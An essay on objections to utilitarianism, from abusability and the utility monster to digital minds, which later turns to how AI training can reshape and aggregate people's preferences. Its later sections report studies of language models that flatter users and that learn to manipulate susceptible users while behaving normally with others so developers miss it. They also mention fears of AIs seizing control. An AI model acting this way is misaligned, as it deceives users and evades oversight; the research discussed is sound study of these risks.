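Mustapha Mond and the employer who lowers his workers' aspirations can both claim to be making people happier. Critics often complain that "utility" is such a loose word that almost anyone can make this claim about almost anything. Some mean that the word has several definitions, which can lead to opposite judgments. Others mean that nobody can work out all the effects of an act, so a person can always claim that some cruelty will do more good than harm. Still others think the word is clear enough, and object that a clear-headed utilitarian will sometimes have to do terrible things.

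These complaints need different answers, and a critic can't make all of them about the same case. Someone who says nobody can tell what would maximise utility can't also claim to know that maximising it would mean killing an innocent person.

### Total, average or least suffering

Suppose one population policy would give a country 100 people with a welfare of 5 each, and another would give it 200 people with a welfare of 3 each.

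| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 5 | 500 | **5** |
| 200 people at 3 | **600** | 3 |

Utilitarians can disagree about whether to maximise total or average happiness, so some will choose a larger population with more total happiness and others a smaller one with a higher average. J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with Bernard Williams, a critic of the theory, compares a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings. The average is the same in both, but he prefers the second and admits that he wouldn't know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise.

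Karl Popper suggested that we should minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. Smart's brother, R. N. Smart, pointed out that anyone who made this their only principle would have to approve of a benevolent tyrant who blew up the world, since that would prevent all future misery.

The definition also affects which harms count as improvements. Suppose that half of a group of 100 people have a happiness level of 8 and the other half have a level of 2. If someone painlessly killed the unhappier half, and the survivors neither knew nor cared, the average would rise from 5 to 8 but the total would fall from 500 to 400. Maximising the total forbids this killing unless the killer can replace the victims with 50 people at level 3.

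Even "happiness" is less definite than it looks. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and some of the rats neglected their food to keep pressing a lever that stimulated them. Smart imagines a man who does his full share of work and spends his evenings stimulating his own brain with a similar switch. The man is contented and enjoys himself. But Smart thinks that calling someone happy also expresses approval of that kind of enjoyment, so two utilitarians could agree on all the facts about this man and still disagree about whether he is happy.

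The complaint that utility is too vague is fair against people who use "the greatest good" as a slogan, but it is easy to answer. Someone who defines the phrase as the total of pleasure minus pain has a definite standard, even if it is hard to apply. The real danger is that a minister will defend one policy by its effect on the total and the next by its effect on the average. He can do this only with policies that change how many people there will be.

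### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the police are holding a man who may know about a planned bombing. Torturing him would reduce welfare by 1,000 units, and the bomb would reduce it by a million. If torture has a 1% chance of preventing the bombing, it prevents an expected loss of 10,000 units, so it seems they should torture him. The verdict changes only if the chance falls below one in a thousand. An officer who wants to go ahead has to claim only that the chance is higher than that, and it would be very hard to prove him wrong.

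Philosophers call this the abusability objection. Those who make it fear that if people generally accept appeals to the greater good, cruel or careless people will find it easier to excuse what they do. They need not think that utilitarians themselves are cruel.

Smart concedes part of this. He thinks it is meaningless to put a number on the probability that a new war will break out, and he says that utilitarianism will lack a secure theoretical basis until someone explains what such probabilities are. He adds that ordinary prudence has the same problem, for example when someone is deciding whether to emigrate.

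Mill answered that every moral creed supplies excuses for evil-doing. All of them have to allow some exceptions to their rules, and those exceptions leave room for self-deception and dishonest argument. Someone who wants to torture a prisoner can appeal to justice or honour as easily as to utility.

Bentham makes a stronger countercharge in *Principles opposing the principle of utility*, a chapter of the *Introduction*. He argued that most people who reject utility end up judging acts by their own feelings of approval and disapproval. He called this the principle of sympathy and antipathy, and wrote that it sometimes agrees with utility and sometimes doesn't, "as it may happen". He thought a real principle should point to something outside the speaker's feelings.

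Mill made a similar point about justice, using the question of whether a cooperative should pay its more talented workers more. One side says that anyone who does his best deserves as much as anyone else, and that talented people already have enough advantages. The other says that a worker who contributes more has earned more, and that refusing him more pay would be a kind of robbery. Mill thought that neither case could be refuted on its own terms, and that only social utility could decide between them.

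This argument has some merit. The officer's claim about the bomb is at least a factual one, and we can look up how often torture has produced true information, but not whether a prisoner deserves to be tortured. But not everyone who rejects utility relies on feeling. "Never torture prisoners" is a plain rule, and a court can tell far more easily whether an officer has broken it than whether he has increased the general happiness. Bentham would ask why we should have that rule, and much of the answer would be about what happens to people in countries without it.

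### Rules and rights

So a utilitarian can have the rule too. Mill relied on such rules for most decisions, and he used lying to explain why small exceptions do more harm than they seem to. A lie may spare someone a moment's embarrassment, but it also slightly weakens people's trust in each other's word, and much of human happiness depends on that trust.

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill gives the rules against harming people a special status. He says that to have a right is to have something society ought to defend you in possessing. A man who owns £10,000 of stock paying 3% has a right to £300 a year, but a man who happens to earn £300 a year has no right to go on earning it. Mill says the only reason he can give why society ought to defend people in this way is general utility.

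But he thought this utility was of an extraordinary kind. We can do without most goods or replace them, but nothing beyond the present moment is worth much to us if anybody stronger can take it away. The need for security is so great, in his view, that a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, and "ought" becomes "must". In the bombing case, then, 1,000 units is far too low an estimate of the harm. It covers the prisoner's pain but leaves out what everyone else loses by living in a country where the police may torture them.

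Mill allowed exceptions to rights. He wrote that to save a life, it may be a duty to steal food or medicine, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him help. He noticed that in such cases we prefer to say that what is usually just is not just here, which lets us keep talking as if justice never gives way.

The twentieth-century utilitarian R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles without calculating. We use the critical level to choose those principles by their effects and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel with perfect knowledge and no bias, who would need only the critical level. Humans need both because we lack knowledge and time, and tend to favour ourselves.

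Utilitarians today often also argue that, because acts like torture and murder nearly always do more harm than good, a calculation that favours one of them is probably mistaken. Suppose officers consider torture in 1,000 cases, that it would prevent a bombing in 10 of them, and that the officers judge correctly 90% of the time. They will approve torture in 9 of those 10 cases, and also in 99 of the other 990. So 99 of their 108 approvals, or 11 in 12, are mistakes, even if they thought carefully about each case.

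Whether the ban is better also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the only harm is the prisoner's pain, at 1,000 units, the 99 mistakes do 99,000 units of harm and the 9 successes prevent almost 9 million. The ban would then do more harm than good. If we also count false leads, revenge attacks and people who stop helping the police, and each mistake does 100,000 units of harm, the total is 9.9 million and the ban is better. The historical record of governments that claimed to be torturing and killing for the greater good suggests that the second figure is nearer the truth, but a utilitarian has to accept that this is a question of evidence.

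Utilitarians can also enforce the ban by punishing everyone who breaks it, whatever their reasons. An officer who truly believes that he can save a city should be willing to go to prison for it, so his unwillingness would suggest that he wasn't sure.

### When someone is sure of an exception

Smart thinks a utilitarian should break a good rule if he is convinced that breaking it would be better this time. People adopt the rule because they care about human happiness, so Smart considers it irrational "rule worship" to keep it when they know that doing so will make people less happy. He treats rules as rules of thumb, which save time and protect us from bias. A man who has informally promised to take the lower-paid of two jobs might do well to keep his word without calculating, because he would probably exaggerate the good he could do with the higher salary.

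Williams compares such rules to a company's automatic system for sending out gas bills. Checking every bill would cost more than putting up with a few wrong ones, so the company lets the system run. But once a clerk has found a mistake in a bill, there is no point in sending it. In the same way, someone who follows a rule only to save time has no reason to follow it once he has spent the time and found an exception.

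This is convincing for rules that save time but much less so for rules that protect us from our own errors. The officer's 99 mistaken approvals all came after he had stopped to think. If the rule exists because people are bad at spotting exceptions, his feeling sure that he has found one is no reason to drop it. Smart's objection is about a person who *knows* that he has found an exception, and most people who feel sure lack that knowledge.

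But the protection depends on how often we make mistakes, so Hare's archangel, who makes none, wouldn't need the rule. If the officers were right 99.9% of the time, they would approve about 10 of the good cases and only about 1 of the bad ones, so about 10 in 11 of their exceptions would be sound.

Williams also worries that an enemy can exploit a utilitarian in a conflict, knowing that the utilitarian must always take the least bad step that will prevent something worse. Suppose the enemy prepares an attack that would do 20 units of harm, and a utilitarian government prevents it with a raid that does 10. The enemy then prepares an attack that would do 100, and the government prevents it with a raid that does 60. Each raid does less harm than the attack it prevents, but together they have done 70 units of harm, and a third will follow. Williams thinks that conflict is more likely to stay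 within limits if people have a firm disposition to hold back, even when doing so may lead to more harm in the particular case.

He expects the utilitarian to reply that this is itself a utilitarian argument for such a disposition. He agrees, and concludes that utilitarianism's fate is "to usher itself from the scene". If the world goes best when hardly anyone thinks as a utilitarian, the theory no longer guides anybody, and he doesn't think what is left should be called utilitarianism.

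A utilitarian can accept most of this and still hold that the theory is true. If an evil demon threatened to torture everyone forever unless we all came to believe a false morality, we ought to let him change our minds, whatever the true morality is. So a theory can be correct even if it would be better for people not to believe it. This seems right, but it does little to reassure someone worried that officials who believe the theory will abuse it.

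### When the sum itself favours harm

In a well-known example, five patients will die unless they get transplants, and a surgeon could save them by killing a healthy man who has come in for a check-up and using his organs. The numbers are clear, with one death instead of five. Utilitarians usually reply that the surgeon should refuse, because people who heard of such a case would stop going to hospital and many more would die.

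Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should do it if nobody will ever find out. They point out that all six would have agreed to the policy beforehand, if none of them knew who would be healthy, because it raises each person's chance of living from 1/6 to 5/6. They also ask their critics what the surgeon should do if Chuck's body could save a million people. A critic who would still refuse must let a million people die, and one who would allow the killing has to say how many lives are enough to justify it. These are good questions, but it isn't absurd to think that a million is enough and five isn't, even if we can't say exactly where the threshold lies.

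Nozick's utility monster is a purer case of utility requiring harm, because nobody has to miscalculate or keep a secret. An apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of pleasure and the monster 100, so maximising the total means giving the monster every apple. If the monster's pleasure from eating people outweighs their suffering, maximising the total also means letting it eat them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick wrote that the theory seems to require us all to be sacrificed "in the monster's maw".

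The problem shrinks only a little if each extra apple adds less to the monster's pleasure than the last. Suppose a person's pleasure is the square root of the number of apples he gets, and the monster's is 100 times the square root of the number it gets. Total pleasure is then greatest when the monster has 10,000 times as many apples as each person. If it shares a harvest with 100 people, it gets about 99% of the apples and each of them gets about 0.01%.

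Parfit doubted that we can really imagine a being whose life is a million times better than that of a very well-off person, so he thought we shouldn't trust our reactions to the example. Monsters also arise under other ways of combining welfare, though this doesn't solve the problem for utilitarians. Under maximin, for example, a being who is always the worst off and gains only a tiny amount from each extra apple would get nearly all of them.

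### Digital minds that gain more than we do

Some philosophers think people may one day build something like Nozick's utility monster. A conscious computer program might need much less energy than a human being, live through more experience in an hour, and feel more intense pleasure. People could make as many copies of it as they had machines to run them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They hold that, in the long run, total well-being would be much greater in a world populated mostly by super-beneficiaries.

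The essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) treats this as a practical danger. It argues that maximising total wellbeing without preferring any species could mean replacing human beings with AIs, and that many people with utilitarian sympathies work at the companies that build AI, above all at Anthropic. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's rough estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior to us.

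The logical part of this argument is sound. If AIs would get more welfare than humans from the same resources, and only total welfare matters, then other things being equal the AIs should have the resources. The evidence about people is much weaker. It consists largely of ties, including friendships and marriages, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These ties don't show what anyone would do if they had to choose between humanity and a larger total of welfare. AI Frontiers accepts that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. The fear is that some of them would run a greater risk of it, for instance by releasing AIs that could take control, even though the public had voted to keep humans in charge.

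### Eigenism

The essay recommends an alternative from *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. He thinks the sale would betray the people of Chicago, and that a mayor should look after the community whose office he holds.

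His theory puts back the multipliers that Bentham left out. An agent u adds up the wellbeing w of every being i, after multiplying it by c, the being's connectedness to that agent:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

This is the utilitarian sum if c is 1 for everybody, and egoism if c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks wants something in between. He treats a person's identity as a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships, and measures how much of the pattern each being carries. When several beings carry the same piece, he divides the credit for it equally among them.

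Suppose Anna's pattern has ten equal pieces. She alone carries six, she and her husband share three, and everyone in their town of 1,000 shares one.

| | Share of the ten pieces | Connectedness to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 + 3/2 + 1/1,000 | 0.7501 |
| Her husband | 3/2 + 1/1,000 | 0.1501 |
| Each other person in the town | 1/1,000 | 0.0001 |

The shares add up to 1, so newcomers can gain connectedness only if others lose it. Hendrycks uses this to answer an AI version of the repugnant conclusion, in which a hundred trillion barely happy AIs have a larger total than a billion flourishing humans. A community can have a pattern too. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100, so the community's score is 100, and a tenth of its pattern is general knowledge that outsiders also carry. If a million strangers with a welfare of 1 arrive, their shares make up nearly all of that tenth, and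 the score falls to about 90.1. A trillion more such strangers would hardly change the score, though they would keep raising the utilitarian total.

But this works only because the newcomers are worse off. If AIs with a welfare of 10,000 each completely replace the community and carry only the general tenth of its pattern, the score is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, ten times what it was. On these figures, replacing humans raises the score whenever an AI's welfare is more than ten times ours. If the AIs carried only a thousandth of the pattern, their welfare would have to be more than a thousand times ours, which is still within the range of the Chicago supercomputer. Eigenism therefore rules out Parfit's crowd of barely happy lives but not a large enough utility monster. Hendrycks could cap how much any one being's wellbeing counts, but a utilitarian could do the same.

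Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, had raised other objections earlier in 2026, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. If someone makes a million copies of a man being tortured, and they all suffer as he does, the copies divide the credit for his pattern, so the theory treats the outcome as hardly any worse. The theory can also treat more misery as an improvement. If the 1,000 people in the community were at −100, and a million strangers at −90 joined them, the score would rise from −100 to about −99.

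Adelstein also objects to the weights. In Hendrycks's illustrative table, a typical person's connectedness to himself is 0.577 and a foreign stranger's connectedness to him is 6.3 × 10⁻¹³, a ratio of about 900 billion (Adelstein gives 360 billion). At that rate, Anna's enjoyment of one meal would count several hundred times as much as the same enjoyment for everyone in India combined. Hendrycks describes the figures as rough guesses, but even if a stranger's weight were a thousand times larger, it would still be close to zero.

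Hendrycks argues that people shouldn't harm strangers because rules against cruelty make cooperation possible, and people who break them lose the trust of others. Mill gave much the same reasons for rights. Both arguments fail when someone is sure that he has found a profitable exception, but a utilitarian who finds one must at least count the victim's loss in full.

### The best utilitarian reply

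A utilitarian can say that nobody knows enough to justify handing the world over to machines to increase total happiness. We judge other people's feelings partly by their behaviour and partly by how similar their bodies are to ours. A program trained on human writing could describe bliss very well without feeling anything. Anyone who says that an AI feels a thousand times as much as we do is making the same kind of claim as the officer who said that torture had a 1% chance of working.

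Doubt about whether AIs can feel isn't enough on its own to rule out replacing humanity with them. If AIs would have 1,000 times our welfare provided they can feel, and there is a 1% chance that they can, their expected welfare is still ten times ours. But the doubt does support waiting, because replacing humanity would be irreversible. If the future is likely to be long, a century spent finding out whether machines can feel would take up only a small part of it.

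There may also be room for both humans and super-beneficiaries. An AI Frontiers essay describes a compromise from Shulman and Bostrom's paper, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy were 100,000 times its present size, humans' share would be ten times everything we have now. The essay objects that this would put humans in a "terrarium", and that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. The second objection is more serious, because a generous plan is no use to people who can't enforce it.

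The compromise would also reduce the total very little, perhaps by one part in ten thousand. Someone who thinks an act is right if it does enough good could gladly accept it. But on Smart's version of the theory, the right act is the one with the best results, so a strict maximiser would want the last 0.01% as well. He could still leave us that share to avoid a war, but he would have that reason only while we were able to fight one.

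## What happens when a machine is told to satisfy people and can change what they want?

The strict maximiser who takes the last 0.01% of the world's resources is imaginary, but computer programs already choose much of what people read and watch, and companies train many of these programs to please their users. Such a program may be able to please people by changing what they want, as well as by giving them what they already want.

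### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). One of his examples is a recommender system, a program that picks the next article or video for each user. Engineers can train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different choices and gradually makes more of those that bring it reward.

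Suppose the machine earns one point for every click. A reader clicks on 40% of the balanced articles it offers. He clicks on 30% of the angry ones at first, but after 20 of them he is angrier and clicks on 70%. Over 100 articles, balanced ones earn 40 points. Angry ones earn 6 points from the first 20 and 56 from the other 80, or 62 in total.

Nobody has to tell the program to make people angry. The articles it chooses affect the reader's tastes, and training favours angry ones because they bring in more clicks, just as it would favour bigger headlines if those did. Unlike the employer who set out to persuade his workers to want less, the program can change what people want without anyone planning it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that people's choices are then poor evidence of what benefits them, because a system can become very good at satisfying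 wants that it helped to create.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed an older worry, that a machine might fill the world with "hedonium", meaning matter arranged to produce the most pleasure for the resources it uses. A machine set to maximise total pleasure would put resources into digital super-beneficiaries rather than people, but it might produce even more pleasure with simple circuits that have no memories, friends or plans, because Bentham's sum counts these only as causes of pleasure. Giving extra weight to higher pleasures, such as enjoying Haydn, would only lead the machine to build whichever circuits could have those pleasures using the fewest resources.

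Nobody knows how to make matter that feels pleasure to order. Russell's argument needs only a program that can influence people.

### A model in which the person can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, state the argument mathematically. They begin with the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a machine can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The task is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the largest expected sum of rewards over a number of steps called the horizon.

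To this they add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges the machine's actions. Each θ has its own reward function. The machine's action a can now change θ as well as the state of the world s, with probabilities

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The same person may therefore score the same action differently at different times, and we can't add up the rewards until we decide which scores to use. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

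In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal when the system next does nothing. He scores each action like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If we score each step by Bob's view at the time, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later step.

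| Steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, even though he starts out hating the idea.

This result assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, so it runs into Jevons's problem again. If the conspiracy theorist's points were worth only a tenth as much, showing him the theories would earn 10 points a step after the first, the same as doing nothing, and could never make up for the bad start. Natural Bob might be expected to object more strongly, given how long the change would last, but the other Bob could then raise his scores in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this could go on forever.

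They also give another example with the same numbers. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has some energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers.

### What common training methods reward

Recommender systems usually receive reward when a user clicks, so they come close to scoring each step by the user's view at the time, which is the method that converts Bob.

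Engineers can instead collect people's ratings, use them to build a reward model (a program that predicts how people would rate something), and then train a system to score well on it. On one interpretation, this method judges everything by a person's initial preferences. Natural Bob is then safe. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers collect his ratings, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Collecting new ratings later may not help, because Bob's new ratings will favor the same things.

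Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare finished answers and the developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so Carroll and colleagues liken the method to judging everything by a person's final preferences. By that standard, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob gives conversion 100 and the unconverted Bob would have given inaction 10.

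These comparisons are loose, and the paper lists RLHF under two different objectives. But they do show that the methods share the weakness of not checking how a preference came about.

One possible remedy is to stop systems from planning far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where a single action changes someone permanently, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile if it raises the average reward per step. For example, a change that loses 500 points and then gains one extra point a day makes up the loss after 500 days. A short horizon rules out slow projects like this, but it also makes the system ignore later harm. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it gets attention immediately and readers lose trust in the site only later. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason.

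### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each. Several fail in a case adapted from Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it.

| Objective | Who judges each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | It converts Bob if there are enough steps. |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It converts Bob at once, because his earlier objections don't count. |
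| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock Bob in, and it makes Derek a poet and keeps him one. |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people change for the better, and still makes Derek a poet. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not affect how he changes | It rules out teaching and therapy, and often leaves the system with nothing to do. |
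| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, ignoring all later steps | It chooses clickbait, and the system can't plan. |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it may turn the person into someone else, as with Derek. |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Often only doing nothing is allowed. |

ParetoUD is the most cautious of these. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores his own conversion at −1,000 and inaction at 100, so the system leaves him alone. Tired Diana's scores are the same, so it leaves her on the couch.

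The rule is not always so cautious. In another example, a man drinks less water than he means to, and a system can get him to drink more only by making him anxious about dehydration. Under ParetoUD, the system should make him moderately anxious, a result Carroll and colleagues consider hard to assess. Applying the rule also requires defining what doing nothing would be, which is difficult for a news feed because it has to show something.

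All these cases are invented, with numbers chosen to make a point. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

### Evidence from real systems

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

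A small group of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction. It first explained, in a statement reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This supports half of Russell's argument. Rewarding approval probably helped produce a model that won users' approval at their expense, and their ratings could not reveal the problem because they approved. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and gave no figures for the effect of each. It also had no evidence that the model changed what anyone wanted in the long run, and the model could have exploited a taste for praise that people already had.

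In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and treat everyone else properly, so a developer who looked at typical conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how real people would react.

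In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, a sycophantic model made people surer that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would therefore reward it for answers that make people less willing to repair their conflicts.

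Some effects of talking to an AI do last. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect was still there two months later. They had told the model to argue against the theory, the reverse of Bob's case. But this was a change in belief, and people can stop believing that the moon landings were faked without any change in what they want.

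Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite two experiments on Facebook. In one, researchers changed what appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users, which altered the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who ran the second experiment, also found that participants used Facebook less after it ended. This comes closer to showing a lasting change in what people want, though merely breaking a habit would have the same effect.

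None of these studies shows that a system in public use has learned from ratings to give people lasting preferences that are easier to satisfy. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a system trained on their ratings or to one that wasn't, and follow both groups for months after they stopped using the systems. They would also need to check whether any change in people's tastes had increased the system's reward.

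### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably change people's preferences, and propose five limits on how they do it. A system may try to improve people's wellbeing only if it:

- doesn't create too much conflict between their immediate wants and their deeper values,
- leads to results that they endorse afterwards,
- keeps the change in their preferences within bounds,
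- doesn't add to the factual errors behind their preferences, and
- keeps their options open when it is unsure what they want.

Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards, so the second limit doesn't protect him. The fourth limit does, if the conspiracy theories are false and the system can detect that. But neither limit would stop the employer who persuades his workers to want less without lying to them.

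To bound influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences we would expect a person to have at each time t with those expected under some baseline, such as the system doing nothing. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, a policy must satisfy

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where T is the last step and δ and B are limits that somebody has to set.

Suppose a girl's liking for maths would have stayed at 40 on a scale of 100, but a system raises it to 45. If it stays at 45, it is 5 points from the baseline every day, and after 100 days the system has used up 500 of its budget B. A lasting benefit therefore uses up the budget sooner than a passing craze of the same size. Kanwal and Tran mean the limit δ to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls how far they are from the baseline. With δ = 5, the system could move the girl's liking 5 points in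 one day but not 1 point a day for six days.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education the baseline could be what a human tutor would do, which helps in the girl's case. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences involve addiction or violence. How well the formula works therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which they leave open, along with the limits and the measure of distance.

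### "Thick" models of value

We could instead try to say which changes are for the better. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a list of preferences doesn't help with this, because it can't distinguish someone who scrolls through a feed for hours because he is addicted from someone who does so because he is absorbed. They don't think principles written in ordinary language are enough either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, telling a model to be helpful doesn't settle whether it should give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts without the answers.

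Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which would record why people hold a value and how it fits with their other values. One existing method uses a language model to interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The aim is to learn what people pay attention to when they choose, such as whether the words are kind, rather than to collect slogans like "pro-life". According to some of the theories that Edelman and colleagues use, a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one.

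This could distinguish Diana from Bob, the conspiracy theorist, since Diana may realise she had forgotten how good exercise makes her feel. But Bob will also say that his old outlook left something out. To reject his answer, we have to rely on the facts about the conspiracy as well as the structure of his values.

The approach also gives a good deal of power to whoever decides what counts as a value. In one version, wanting to be rich doesn't count, because money is only a means to other things. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Kanwal and Tran object that the models don't include a method for training a system to use them.

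### What developers say they are aiming for

The companies that build chatbots have not adopted the greatest happiness principle as an objective. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should not pursue that goal on their own. It wants the models to follow instructions within set limits, because otherwise the company would have to decide moral questions for everyone.

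OpenAI sets out these limits in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means understanding what people intend and value rather than obeying them literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model comparing job offers. The model may take account of a user's earlier wish for predictable hours if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

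Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also check with people when they might not endorse their own request on reflection. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

Anthropic has a similar document for its model Claude, called a constitution. Mowshowitz thinks it relies more on character and virtue than the Model Spec, which relies more on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and in that case relying on Claude is fine.

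These are statements of intent, and OpenAI accepts that its current models do not fully follow the new Model Spec. Both companies also rely on what people would endorse on reflection, which is a much better guide than a thumbs-up, but a model can still change what that is. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant could ask whether she endorses this on reflection. But if it has spent the past month soothing her worries about her health because she rated it higher when it did, she will sincerely say yes.

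## How does AI training add up the preferences of different people?

Bob and Alice each had their own system, but a company that trains one chatbot for millions of people also has to decide what the chatbot should do when those people disagree. In practice, a statistical formula that Ernst Zermelo used in 1929 to rate players in tournaments determines much of this.

### From many comparisons to one score

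All the leading AI labs use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). The developer pools many people's choices between pairs of answers and fits one reward model to them all. The developer then trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before.

The developer adds up people's preferences when fitting the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this step treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared standard. That is reasonable when people compare answers to an arithmetic problem, where anyone who prefers the wrong answer has made a mistake, but much less reasonable when they judge how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving.

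To fit the scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the chance that a person chooses answer A over answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

where u_A and u_B are the person's utilities for the two answers. This is the logistic function of the difference between them. With no difference the chance is 50%. A difference of 2 raises it to 88% and a difference of 4 to 98%, so doubling the strength of the preference adds only 10 percentage points.

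Suppose 60 people prefer A by 2 units and 40 prefer B by 4.

| | People | Chance that each chooses A | Total for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A by 2 | 60 | 88.1% | +120 |
| Prefer B by 4 | 40 | 1.8% | −160 |
| Everyone | 100 | 53.6% | −40 |

B's total is 40 units higher, but A wins 53.6% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model ranks A first. Even if each of the forty people who prefer B preferred it by 400 units, A would still win 52.8% of the comparisons, because the most they can do is choose B every time.

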